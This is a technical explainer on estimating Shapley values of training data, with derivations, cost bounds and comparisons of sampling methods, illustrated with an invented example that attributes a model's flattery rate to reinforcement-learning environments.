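# Approximating Shapley values of training data, from small models to frontier reinforcement learning

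## What the Shapley value of training data is and why it cannot be computed exactly

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. It gives each player the average amount that player adds to the result when everyone joins one at a time in a random order. In machine learning, the players are pieces of training data, and the result is a measurement of the trained model, such as its accuracy on a test set or how often it shows some unwanted behavior. A company buying data might use these values to split a payment among the sellers, and a developer might use them to find out which part of the training caused an unwanted behavior.

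The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum and published the paper usually cited for it, "A Value for n-Person Games", in 1953. In its opening, quoted in the textbook chapter *The Shapley Value* (2007), he argues that players should be able to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" and used it to divide a harvest between a landlord and the peasants working the field. Two papers applied the idea to training data in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how to compensate each of a thousand patients whose records train a model to predict heart disease. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the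 Shapley Value*, described a market for medical records that they were building with a large US hospital, which required dividing the analysts' payments among the patients.

### Players, utilities and the formula

A player is the unit that receives a value, which can be a single training example or a whole dataset. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, treat the single example as the special case in which each data owner contributes one point. Ghorbani and Zou had already valued larger players, 22 British health centers, by how much each center's patient data contributed to predicting cancer. For colon cancer, one center, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value.

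The utility function, written v, assigns a number to every set of players. Usually v(S) is the score of a model trained only on the data of the players in S. Since training on the same data with different random seeds gives different scores, v(S) strictly means the average over seeds. The empty set scores zero by convention. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that this loses no generality, because subtracting the same baseline from every utility leaves the differences between sets unchanged.

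Those differences are what the value is made of. The marginal contribution of player i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in utility when i joins. With n players in all, the ordering form of the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where π runs over all n! orders of the players and P is the set of players who come before i in that order. The subset form gives the same number:

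$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here N is the full set of players. The weight comes from the random order. Player i is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, so each number of players from 0 to n − 1 is ahead of it with probability 1/n. For a given number, every set of that many other players is equally likely. A player's effect on an empty or nearly complete training set therefore counts for a good deal, even though the vast majority of subsets are mid-sized.

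Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a record depends on the learning algorithm, the metric and the rest of the training set. The same record may be valuable to one model and useless to another.

### Environments and rollouts

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into a usable assistant or agent. In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

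An environment is a set of tasks together with the grader. One environment might contain software bugs and reward a fix when the project's tests pass, while another might contain mathematics problems with known answers. A rollout is one attempt at one task, including every step the model takes. The rollouts are the training data, so the model generates its own data during training.

This makes leaving out an environment different from deleting rows from a file. A model that has never practiced on the software bugs will also produce slightly different rollouts on the mathematics problems. The definition of utility still applies, since v(S) is the score of whatever model comes out of training on the environments in S. Each environment is then a player, and the formula does not change.

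### Three environments worked by hand

Suppose a developer post-trains a model on environments A, B and C and finds that it flatters the user in 40 percent of test conversations. The starting model never did this. The developer then trains on every other combination as well, and gets these (invented) percentages:

| Environments | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
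| Flattery, % | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

C adds 10 points no matter what else is present. A and B do nothing separately, but together they add 30. Three players can join in six orders, and each order gives every environment one marginal contribution:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
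| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The Shapley values are 15, 15 and 10, which add up to the 40 points the developer set out to explain. In every order, whichever of A and B arrives later is credited with the 30 points, and each is later in half the orders, so each averages 15. Shapley's 1967 paper describes the same situation in a market for gloves, where a left glove and a right glove are worthless apart but sell for a dollar as a pair, and each owner's value is 50 cents.

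Leave-one-out is the more obvious calculation. It removes one player from the full set and measures how much the utility falls, which gives 30 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. These sum to 70, even though the behavior occurs only 40 percent of the time, because removing either A or B loses the same 30 points and leave-one-out counts them for both. It is still the right calculation for a developer who wants to know how much the utility would fall if only A were removed.

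Training on each environment alone gives 0, 0 and 10. A developer who screened environments this way would clear A and B and miss three quarters of the problem.

The Shapley value gives each player a share of the total utility. A's share of 15 points is an average of cases where A adds nothing and cases where it adds 30, and no single change to the training set in this example moves the flattery rate by 15 points. Using A's share to predict the effect of removing A would therefore give an error of 15 points. The three calculations agree only when the utility is additive, meaning that each player adds the same amount whatever the others are. C does so in this example, so all three calculations give it 10 points.

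### Four axioms, and the arguments about them

The usual case for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies these four axioms together:

- Null player: a player that never changes the utility of any set receives zero.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive equal values.
- Linearity: if a utility is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values under the two.
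- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full set.

The first three do not determine the formula, even up to a constant, because leave-one-out also meets them. It fails only efficiency, as the total of 70 shows. Ghorbani and Zou list only these three (with plain addition in place of weighted sums) and incorrectly state that they determine the formula up to a constant.

Efficiency is also the axiom that machine-learning researchers have disputed most. *Beta Shapley* (2021) points out that doubling every value violates efficiency but doesn't change the ranking of the data, and *Data Banzhaf* (2022) adds that tasks such as finding bad data need only the ranking. Dropping efficiency allows a broader family of rules, the semivalues, which also average marginal contributions but can weight set sizes differently. The objection to efficiency seems right for cleaning a dataset, but it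 is weaker when the aim is to explain a measured behavior, because "A accounts for 15 of the 40 points" means little unless the shares add up to 40.

*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reports an argument by Yan and Procaccia that the linearity axiom is mainly a technical requirement with no natural meaning in machine learning, and *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) also calls its usefulness questionable. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), however, gives the axiom a practical use: a player's value for a whole test set is the sum of its values for the individual test points. The axiom fits a flattery rate well, because the rate is an average over test conversations. It fits less well when a threshold is applied to the rate. If the same eight models score 1 when they flatter in more than 20 percent of conversations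 and 0 otherwise, A and B each get a value of one half and C gets zero.

The null-player and symmetry axioms have more defenders. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* calls them the fairness axioms that any sound method should respect. But *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) objects that symmetry gives a dataset and an exact copy of it the same value, so whoever made the copy earns as much as whoever collected the data. It proposes putting the players in groups that join in a fixed sequence. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) argues that the null-player axiom presupposes additive contributions. That objection looks mistaken, because the axiom applies only to a player that makes no difference to any set, and a player can meet that condition however strongly the others interact.

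### Why an exact answer takes 2ⁿ trainings

Each player is either in a set or out of it, so n players form 2ⁿ sets. The subset formula for one player compares every set without that player to the same set with the player added. These comparisons use all 2ⁿ utilities, and Jia and colleagues accordingly give the complexity of exact computation as on the order of 2ⁿ. The other players' values can be computed from the same utilities. Each utility is the score of a trained model, so measuring it takes one retraining (a complete training run done only to measure that set), or several if the scores are noisy.

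Three environments require eight models, including the starting model, which needs no training. Ten environments require 1,024 models, twenty require more than a million, and three hundred would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The developer can't skip any of the sets without knowing something about them, because every set's utility affects every player's value. Suppose the developer had misjudged the run on A and B together, and the true figure was 36 percent instead of 30. The values of A and B would each rise by 1 and the value of C would fall by 2, although C took no part in that run. In a game with no known structure, an error in the estimated utility of any untrained set could change the values in this way. If the developer knew that the utility was additive, one run per environment would be enough.

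So every practical method is approximate. It can train on a random sample of sets or orderings, which introduces statistical error, or it can assume that the utility has a structure that simplifies the calculation, for instance that a model requiring less compute can approximate it.

### Testing an estimate

The direct way to check an approximation is to compare it with exact values on a problem small enough to enumerate. Few large-scale studies can do this, so most researchers use an easier test of whether the values predict the results of retraining on subsets that were not used to estimate those values.

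*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, retrains a model on each, and measures each model's output on a test example. The tester also adds up the estimated values of the training examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured outputs, usually averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs do, and 0 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated.

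Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 models for a reliable score. The benchmarks in the software library *dattri* (2024) use 50, each trained on half the data. These numbers are enough partly because the score is averaged over test examples. This averaging is not possible when the only output is a single behavior, and a rank correlation from 50 subsets has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true correlation is near zero.

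Run-to-run noise lowers the score further, even for a perfect method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the ordinary correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the real variance between subsets, and R is the number of trainings averaged per subset. The rank correlation shrinks similarly. For a small image classifier, the estimated λ was 3.43, so perfect predictions would show a correlation of about 0.48 with one training per subset and 0.77 with the customary five. On two language tasks, with the older models BERT and GPT-2, λ was only 0.19 and 0.39. Two trainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it, and in the paper's experiments this reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

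The LDS has limitations that more retraining would not fix, and the three environments show them. When the test subsets are the three pairs, the Shapley values predict 30 for A and B and 25 for each pair that includes C, while the measured rates are 30, 10 and 10. The order is right, so the LDS is 1, even though two of the three predictions are 15 points too high. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation does not measure whether predicted changes have the correct size. Leave-one-out also scores 1 on these pairs, so the test doesn't distinguish it from the Shapley value. When the test subsets are the single environments, C has the lowest Shapley value but the highest measured rate after retraining, and the LDS is −1 even though the Shapley values are exact. A low LDS can therefore mean that the estimate is poor, or that the players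 interact so strongly that no sum of separate values would predict well.

The other common test is to remove data and measure how performance changes. Ghorbani and Zou removed patients from a training set in order of value, retraining as they went, and found that accuracy improved when they removed the lowest-valued patients first. They also showed that mislabeled examples tended to rank lowest. Such tests need few retrainings and measure a result people want.

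These tests are weaker evidence that the values are accurate, though, partly because they can be too easy. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if replacing a bad point with a clean one never hurts performance, whatever else is in the set, then exact Shapley values separate the clean data from the bad perfectly. A crude estimate will often do the same, since it only has to rank the bad points below the clean ones, which it could do even with every value wrong by a factor of three.

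Even exact Shapley values can be a poor guide to choosing data. Wang and colleagues describe three data owners who each have a Shapley value of one third. In one version, each owner holds a different third of what the model needs. In the other, owners 1 and 2 hold the same two thirds and owner 3 holds the remainder. Dropping owner 1 removes a third of the performance in the first version and none in the second. Wang and colleagues show that, over all possible utility functions, no procedure that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee a better comparison of two subsets than a coin flip. Real utility functions are less extreme than that worst case, but Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that the problem occurs in practice because the highest-valued points may be duplicates of one another or all come from one class, so a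 training set built from them leaves gaps. A removal test may go badly because the estimate is poor or because adding up values is a poor way to choose data, and the test result alone doesn't show which.

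## Sampling random orderings of the data

The Shapley value is an average over all n! orders in which the players could join, so a random sample of those orders is enough to estimate it. Researchers use this method, called permutation sampling, as the baseline for other approximations. It makes no assumptions about how the players interact, but it requires retraining the model many times.

### Permutation sampling

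The developer puts the players in a random order, trains a model on the first player's data, then trains a new model on the first two players' data, and continues adding players until all the data is included. The change in score when a player is added is one sample of that player's marginal contribution. The developer repeats this with new random orderings and averages each player's samples.

Suppose that in the flattery example the first ordering is B, A, C. The rates measured after adding each one are 0, 30 and 40 percent, so B gets 0, A gets 30 and C gets 10. If the second ordering is A, C, B, then A gets 0, C gets 10 and B gets 30. The averages are now 15 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C, which happen to be the exact values. Two orderings that both put B before A would have given A 30, B 0 and C 10.

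A's contribution is 0 or 30 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 15 points. The standard error after m orderings is 15/√m, which is 3 points after 25 orderings and 1.5 after 100. C's estimate is exact after one ordering because C always adds 10. Sampling error is therefore largest for the players that interact most.

The estimates are unbiased, since every ordering is equally likely. After any number of orderings, they add up to the score of the full set, because the score changes within each ordering add up to it. An ordering takes about n retrainings, since each trained model's score is both the "after" measurement for one player and the "before" measurement for the next.

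### Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley

The last steps of an ordering use the largest training sets and usually change the score least when there are thousands of examples. Ghorbani and Zou designed Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley to skip these steps. Before each step, the algorithm compares the current score with the score of the full set. Once the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance, it stops training and records a contribution of zero for every remaining player in that ordering. Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on how much one model's score varies when they resample the test set.

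When Ghorbani and Zou cut off every ordering after its first quarter, the resulting values had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the values from complete orderings. This cutoff removes three quarters of the retrainings. If training compute is proportional to the amount of data, it removes about fifteen sixteenths of the compute, because the early sets are small.

Truncation also introduces a bias that sampling more orderings won't remove. The contributions it skips add up to less than the tolerance, but they can be individually large and cancel out. Suppose that one player always adds 40 points, a second always adds 20 and a third always subtracts 20, so the full set scores 40. Whenever the first player comes first, the score is already 40, so the algorithm stops and counts the other two players' contributions as zero. This happens in a third of the orderings, so the estimates for those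 two players shrink from 20 and −20 to about 13 and −13, and a developer looking for harmful data would underestimate the harm by a third.

Ending orderings early saves the most when there are many players and each adds little. It may save nothing when there are a few large players. In the flattery example, no pair of environments comes within 10 points of the full rate, so a tolerance below 10 never ends an ordering early. A tolerance of 12 would end the two orderings that begin with A and B before C is added, which would lower C's value from 10 to 6.7.

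The algorithm works the same way when each player is a group. Ghorbani and Zou used it to value 146 demographic groups of hospital patients in a training set of 60,000 records. The algorithm is still used for small models. In 2026, Tian and colleagues applied it to logistic and ridge regression, but for the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B they used FreeShap, which replaces the language model with a learner that needs less computation.

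The developer also has to decide when to stop drawing orderings. A common rule, used in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Kujawa and colleagues, 2023), is to stop when the values have changed by less than 5 percent on average over the last 100 orderings. But a running average of many samples changes slowly even when it is still some way from the true value. After 1,000 orderings, the typical error is about three times the typical change over the last 100, so a 5 percent change suggests an error of around 15 percent.

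### How many orderings guarantee a given error

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded samples is likely to be from its expected value. If a player's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width r, then after m orderings

$$P\left(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge e\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2me^2}{r^2}\right)$$

where the hat marks the estimate and e is the largest acceptable error. With n players, the probability that at least one estimate misses by e or more is at most n times this bound. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for m gives

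$$m=\frac{r^2\ln(2n/d)}{2e^2}$$

The number of orderings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of players, n, but halving the error requires four times as many. Each ordering takes about n retrainings.

Jia and colleagues give a much larger count, 2r²n ln(2n/d)/e², but only because they define r and e differently. Their r is the range of the utility. If the utility lies between 0 and r, a player can raise or lower it by as much as r, so the contributions span a width of 2r, which multiplies the count by four. Their e limits the square root of the total squared error over all players. The simplest way to guarantee this is to keep each player's error below e/√n, which multiplies the count by n.

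*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) sets the width r to 1 when the utility is prediction accuracy. That is safe only if extra data never lowers accuracy. Otherwise, the contributions can range from −1 to 1, so r must be 2, and the guarantee needs four times as many orderings as the paper states.

For ten players, an error of 0.1r and a failure probability of 5 percent, the formula gives ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 orderings. That is 3,000 retrainings, nearly three times what it would take to train on every subset and get the exact answer:

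| Players | Orderings for the guarantee | Retrainings | Subsets in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 309 | 3,708 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 335 | 6,700 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 | about 10³⁰ |

The formula can exceed the number of subsets because it counts a retraining every time a subset comes up, even if the developer has already trained on it. A developer who saved every score would need at most 1,023 retrainings for ten players.

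The guarantee has to hold for any utility with the given range, including the worst one, where each contribution is at one end of the range or the other with equal probability, as A's is in the flattery example. For ten such players, a normal approximation gives about 200 orderings, so the guarantee's 300 isn't far above what's needed. But if the contributions had a standard deviation of r/10 instead of r/2, about eight orderings, or 80 retrainings, would give roughly the same accuracy. The developer doesn't know the standard deviation in advance but can estimate it from the first few orderings.

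An error of 0.1r may also be too large to be useful. If the full set scores r, the average value among ten players is 0.1r, the same as the error bound. Among 100 players, the average is 0.01r, a tenth of the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.01r for 100 players would take about 41,000 orderings and 4 million retrainings. The number of orderings grows logarithmically with the number of players only if the acceptable error stays fixed, and the acceptable error usually has to shrink as the total is divided among more players.

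Measured errors depend heavily on the problem. Ghorbani and Zou compared their estimates with exact values for logistic regression on 4 to 14 synthetic data points and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. Wu and colleagues valued images of clothing with a simple probabilistic classifier, using 1,000 orderings and repeating the whole calculation 50 times. They judged that the estimates varied too much between repetitions, relative to their size, for use in a data market.

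### Run-to-run noise

These calculations leave out the variation in each subset's score from one random seed to another. A marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, so if each score has noise variance s² and the seeds are independent, the contribution has noise variance 2s². Averaging over m orderings reduces this to 2s²/m. For a fixed amount of compute, drawing new orderings with new seeds is better than retraining on the same subsets, because it reduces the sampling error as well as the seed noise.

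A 2022 experiment by Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia in *Data Banzhaf* is the best-known demonstration of the problem. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and gave 10 percent of them wrong labels. They then sampled 50,000 subsets and trained a small image classifier on each with five different random seeds. This gave five sets of values that differed only because of the seeds. The average rank correlation between the sets was about 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were almost entirely noise. The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, reached 0.86, though with a different estimator.

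This setup was unusually hard for permutation sampling. Fifty thousand subsets are enough for only about 25 orderings of 2,000 images, and each contribution was measured by adding one image to about 1,000 others on average. Another test in the paper suggests how much the number of players matters. Wang and Jia again mislabeled 10 percent of the data, then flagged the 10 percent of points with the lowest Shapley values, using 100,000 samples for every dataset. On three image datasets of 2,000 points, between 13 and 15 percent of the flagged points were mislabeled, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. On nine tabular datasets of 200 points, between 22 and 65 percent were. The datasets and models also differed, so the number of players may not explain the whole gap.

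Later studies of language models found less noise, but they measured the scores of subsets and single removals rather than repeated Shapley rankings. Vary and colleagues found that the noise ratio λ (the variance due to seeds divided by the real variance between subsets) was much lower for BERT and GPT-2 than for the image classifier. But their subsets were random halves of the data, which differ in thousands of examples, while a marginal contribution depends on one player. If the utility is roughly additive, the real variance between halves is about n/4 times the variance between the players' values. The noise variance of a single marginal contribution is then λn/2 times the variance between values.

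For their GPT-2 experiment, with a λ of 0.39 and 4,656 chunks of training text, the ratio is about 900. Bringing the noise down to the size of the real differences between chunks would therefore take about 900 orderings, or more than 4 million fine-tuning runs. If the same text were divided at random into 20 large players, the ratio would be about 4, and four orderings would be enough. So a model that is far too noisy for valuing single examples can still be suitable for valuing large datasets.

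Direct measurements of single removals support this. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing each of 50 chosen examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 used to train GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, it trained the model once on the full data and once without each chosen example, which took 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and the same batches apart from the missing example, so part of the noise canceled out. The measured effects had average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the predictions of two gradient-based methods, so they weren't pure noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) similarly found that, in a small network predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between predicted and measured removal effects was close to zero for individual runs but rose after averaging over a very large number of seeds, even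 without matching the seeds between runs. In October 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) still warned that random variation in training makes leave-one-out retraining an unreliable standard for judging attribution methods.

Matching seeds can also change what the values mean. Watson and colleagues distinguish a player's contribution under one fixed sequence of training steps from its average contribution over all possible random sequences. The average is the usual target, but it takes more computation to estimate. Their experiments measure the fixed version, keeping the data in the same sequence and only inserting the new point. A developer who wants the average can still use the same seed for both runs used to measure each contribution, as long as the seed changes from one ordering to the next.

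Noise also affects truncation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance due to the choice of test questions. Ghorbani and Zou's tolerance accounts only for the variance due to the test set. With noise like that in the language-model experiment, a score's true standard deviation would be about 1.7 times what their method measures, and some orderings would stop early because of a lucky seed.

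Rates of a specific behavior can be more stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times on documents drawn from the same pool and measured how often it used comprehensions instead of loops in its code. The five rates were similar, even though the documents, the training run and the roughly 200 scored answers all varied. This result covers only one behavior in one model, and the fine-tuning was designed to produce a clear effect.

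A developer of a very large model may not be able to afford enough repeated runs to measure the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation in score between the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This indicates how noisy a score is, but it doesn't average out the noise.

### Sampling by subset size

In permutation sampling, a player's contribution depends partly on how early it happens to join. A player that joins first often turns an untrained model into a working one, but the same player may change almost nothing if it joins last. Stratified sampling removes this source of variation by estimating the average contribution separately for each subset size and averaging those estimates.

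For A in the flattery example, the average contribution is 0 when A joins first, 15 when it joins second and 30 when it joins last. The overall variance is 225, and the differences between these three averages account for 150 of it, so sampling each set size equally often removes two thirds of the variance. The developer can reduce it further because only the middle position involves chance. They need just one comparison to measure what A adds to the empty set and one to measure what it adds to B and C together, so they can use all remaining samples on sets of one.

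Wu and colleagues prove that the best allocation samples each set size in proportion to the standard deviation of the contributions at that size. Since these standard deviations are unknown, they take more samples from small sets, reasoning that one more example matters less as the training set grows. On nine datasets of 100 points, with logistic regression and 150 samples per point, stratified sampling reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 22 to 43.

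The reduction in retrainings is smaller. Permutation sampling gets 150 contributions for each of 100 players from about 15,000 retrainings, because neighboring players in an ordering share models. Wu and colleagues' version trains two models for every contribution, so it needs 30,000 retrainings for the same number of contributions. The improvement per retraining is therefore a factor of about 11 to 21. Wu and colleagues' estimates also no longer add up exactly to the full score.

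For 100 players, Wu and colleagues' theoretical bound requires about 31 times as many samples per player as the corresponding bound for permutation sampling, even though their method's measured variance is far lower. As in the ten-player calculation, the bound predicts typical error poorly.

It is less clear whether the measured gain would carry over to language models. Wu and colleagues used classical models such as logistic regression and decision trees, which have little or no run-to-run noise, and stratification would not reduce the run-to-run noise of language models. Their preference for small sets would also be a mistake when players work only in combination. A adds nothing to the empty set, and in a larger collection it would add nothing to most small sets, because they would not contain B. It would be safer to estimate the standard deviation at each set size from a pilot sample.

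Watson and colleagues go further and leave out most set sizes. They argue that large sets take a lot of computation to train on and that adding one more example to them has little effect, while very small sets produce poor, erratic models. Their method, δ-Shapley, samples only from a middle band of sizes, between a third and two thirds of the data, or only from a low band, between 20 and 30 percent. The resulting values had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 with those from ordinary permutation sampling. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the low band cut the computing time from 817 seconds to 82. For a neural network that classified clothing images, the middle band made the calculation only 1.7 times as fast. With a pretrained network and small sets, the speedup was about fourfold.

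These savings change what the method estimates. Suppose that two of many environments, A and B, produce 30 points of flattery only when both are present. A's contribution to a random set is 30 points if the set contains B and zero otherwise, so on average it is 30 times the fraction of the other environments in the set. Sets in the middle band contain half of the other environments on average, so A's estimated value is the correct 15 points. Sets in the low band contain a quarter on average, so the estimate is only 7.5. If the behavior needs three environments together, even the middle band credits each one with only about 26 percent of the effect instead of a third. Watson and colleagues got their high correlations when valuing individual examples in classification datasets, where such combinations probably matter less than they might among whole environments.

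## Getting more information from each retraining

In permutation sampling, each trained model helps estimate at most two players' values. But a model trained on a random half of 100 environments provides some information about all 100, since each was either included or left out. A developer who trains models on many random subsets can therefore use the same runs to estimate every environment's value.

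### Comparing runs with and without a player

The simplest version includes each player in a run with probability one half. For each player, the developer takes the mean score of the runs that included it and subtracts the mean score of the runs that left it out. In the flattery example, the four sets containing A have a mean rate of 20 percent and the other four have a mean of 5 percent, so A gets 15 percentage points. The same eight rates give 15 points for B and 10 for C.

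This difference estimates the Banzhaf value, which is a player's marginal contribution averaged with equal weight over all subsets of the others:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives each individual set the same weight. With many players, nearly all of the Banzhaf weight therefore falls on sets of about half the players. The two values agree when players interact only in pairs, as A and B do.

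*Data Banzhaf* proposed the Banzhaf value for training data and named its estimator "maximum sample reuse". If the utility has range r, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 2r² ln(2n/d)/e² retrainings keep the error for each of n players below e, with failure probability d. For 100 players, an error of 0.1r and a failure probability of 5 percent, that is about 1,660 retrainings. Permutation sampling needs 41,500 for the same guarantee on Shapley values, or 166,000 if contributions can be negative as well as positive. To limit the total squared error over all players instead, the Banzhaf estimator needs on the order of n log n retrainings.

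This saving requires giving up the efficiency axiom, so the values may not add up to the total effect. Suppose that three environments produce 40 points of flattery only when all three are present. Each environment adds 40 points when both of the others are present and nothing in the other three cases, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 10. The three Banzhaf values add up to 30, whereas the Shapley values are 13.3 each and add up to 40. If the behavior needed five environments, each would have a Banzhaf value of 2.5, and the five values would add up to 12.5, less than a third of the total effect.

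Rescaling the values to the right total doesn't fix this. Suppose a fourth environment always adds 10 points, whichever others are included. All four then have a Banzhaf value of 10, and the rate with all four is 50. Rescaling gives each environment 12.5, which is too high for the fourth.

When two players merge into one, the new player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their old ones, which is not generally true of Shapley values. In the example with three environments, merging two that each have a Banzhaf value of 10 gives a player with a Banzhaf value of 20, but their combined Shapley value falls from 26.7 to 20. This matters for environments because the line between one environment and two is often arbitrary.

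### Group testing

*Data Banzhaf* proves that the same simple subtraction cannot give Shapley values, however the subsets are drawn. Jia and colleagues had already found a less direct way to reuse runs by adapting group testing, which finds defective items by testing pools of items instead of each one separately.

In each run, their algorithm draws a set size k between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), which favors very small and very large sets. It picks a random set of that size, trains on it and records the score. To compare players i and j, it adds the scores of the sets that contain i but not j and subtracts the scores of the sets that contain j but not i. Dividing this total by the total number of runs and multiplying by Z = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two Shapley values. The algorithm then looks for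 a list of values that matches all the estimated differences to within a tolerance and adds up to the score of the full set.

With three environments, a set is equally likely to contain one or two, and Z is 3. The sets with A but not C have rates of 0 and 30, and the sets with C but not A have rates of 10 and 10. Each of the six possible sets has probability 1/6, so the expected estimate of A's value minus C's is 3 × (30 − 20)/6, or 5 points. The difference between A and B is zero. Since the three values must total 40, they are 15 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C.

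Jia and colleagues prove that the method needs on the order of n(log n)² retrainings, compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. These rates describe growth with n and omit the constants, which are large. For 100 players, with the same error and failure probability as before, their bound is about 700,000 retrainings, more than four times the 166,000 for permutation sampling.

Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, tightened the analysis, which lowers the figure to about 204,000. They also simplified the algorithm by adding an imaginary player that never affects the score. Its Shapley value is zero, so the estimated difference between a real player and the imaginary one is already an estimate of the real player's value. The algorithm then has only n differences to estimate instead of n(n − 1)/2, and the bound falls to about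 32,000. (Wang and Jia describe the two savings as factors of 8 and 2, which leaves out other differences between the formulas.)

Even so, Wang and Jia report that several studies, including their own test of the improved version, found no clear advantage over permutation sampling. One reason is that a run contributes to the comparison between two players only if it includes exactly one of them. The share of such runs is 2/Z, which is 19 percent for 100 players and falls as players are added.

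Group testing is also less precise because it uses whole scores, while permutation sampling uses differences between the scores of similar training sets. Suppose that every non-empty subset of 100 players scores 60 percent, so that all players are worth the same. After 10,000 retrainings, permutation sampling would estimate the difference between two players with a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for group testing. Subtracting 60 from every score first would eliminate group testing's error without changing the true differences between players.

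As with permutation sampling, the acceptable error has to shrink as players are added. Tamine and colleagues studied how quickly it must shrink when the players are whole datasets and the utility depends smoothly on the pooled data. In that setting, adding one dataset to k others changes the utility by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. Averaging over all k gives a Shapley value proportional to (log n)/n, so the error has to fall faster than that to stay small relative to the value. For permutation sampling, their worst-case analysis requires more than the order of n²/(log n)² orderings. In their synthetic test, the error fell faster than this analysis predicts because most contributions to large sets were small.

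### The Shapley value as a regression

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Among all lists of values x that add up to the score of the full set, they minimize

$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N} w(|S|)\left(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\right)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The Shapley values are therefore the best additive approximation to the utility under these weights. With three players, all the weights are equal, and the values that sum to 40 and best fit the six flattery rates are 15, 15 and 10. The fit is poor for some sets. For A and C together, it predicts 25 percent, but the measured rate is 10 percent.

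KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits this regression to a random sample of the sets. They designed it to explain single predictions, so the players are input features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and measuring a set's utility takes one run of a trained model. The same mathematics applies when measuring utility requires retraining the model. If the utility is additive, about n suitable sets give the exact answer. Otherwise, the error depends on how far the utility is from additive.

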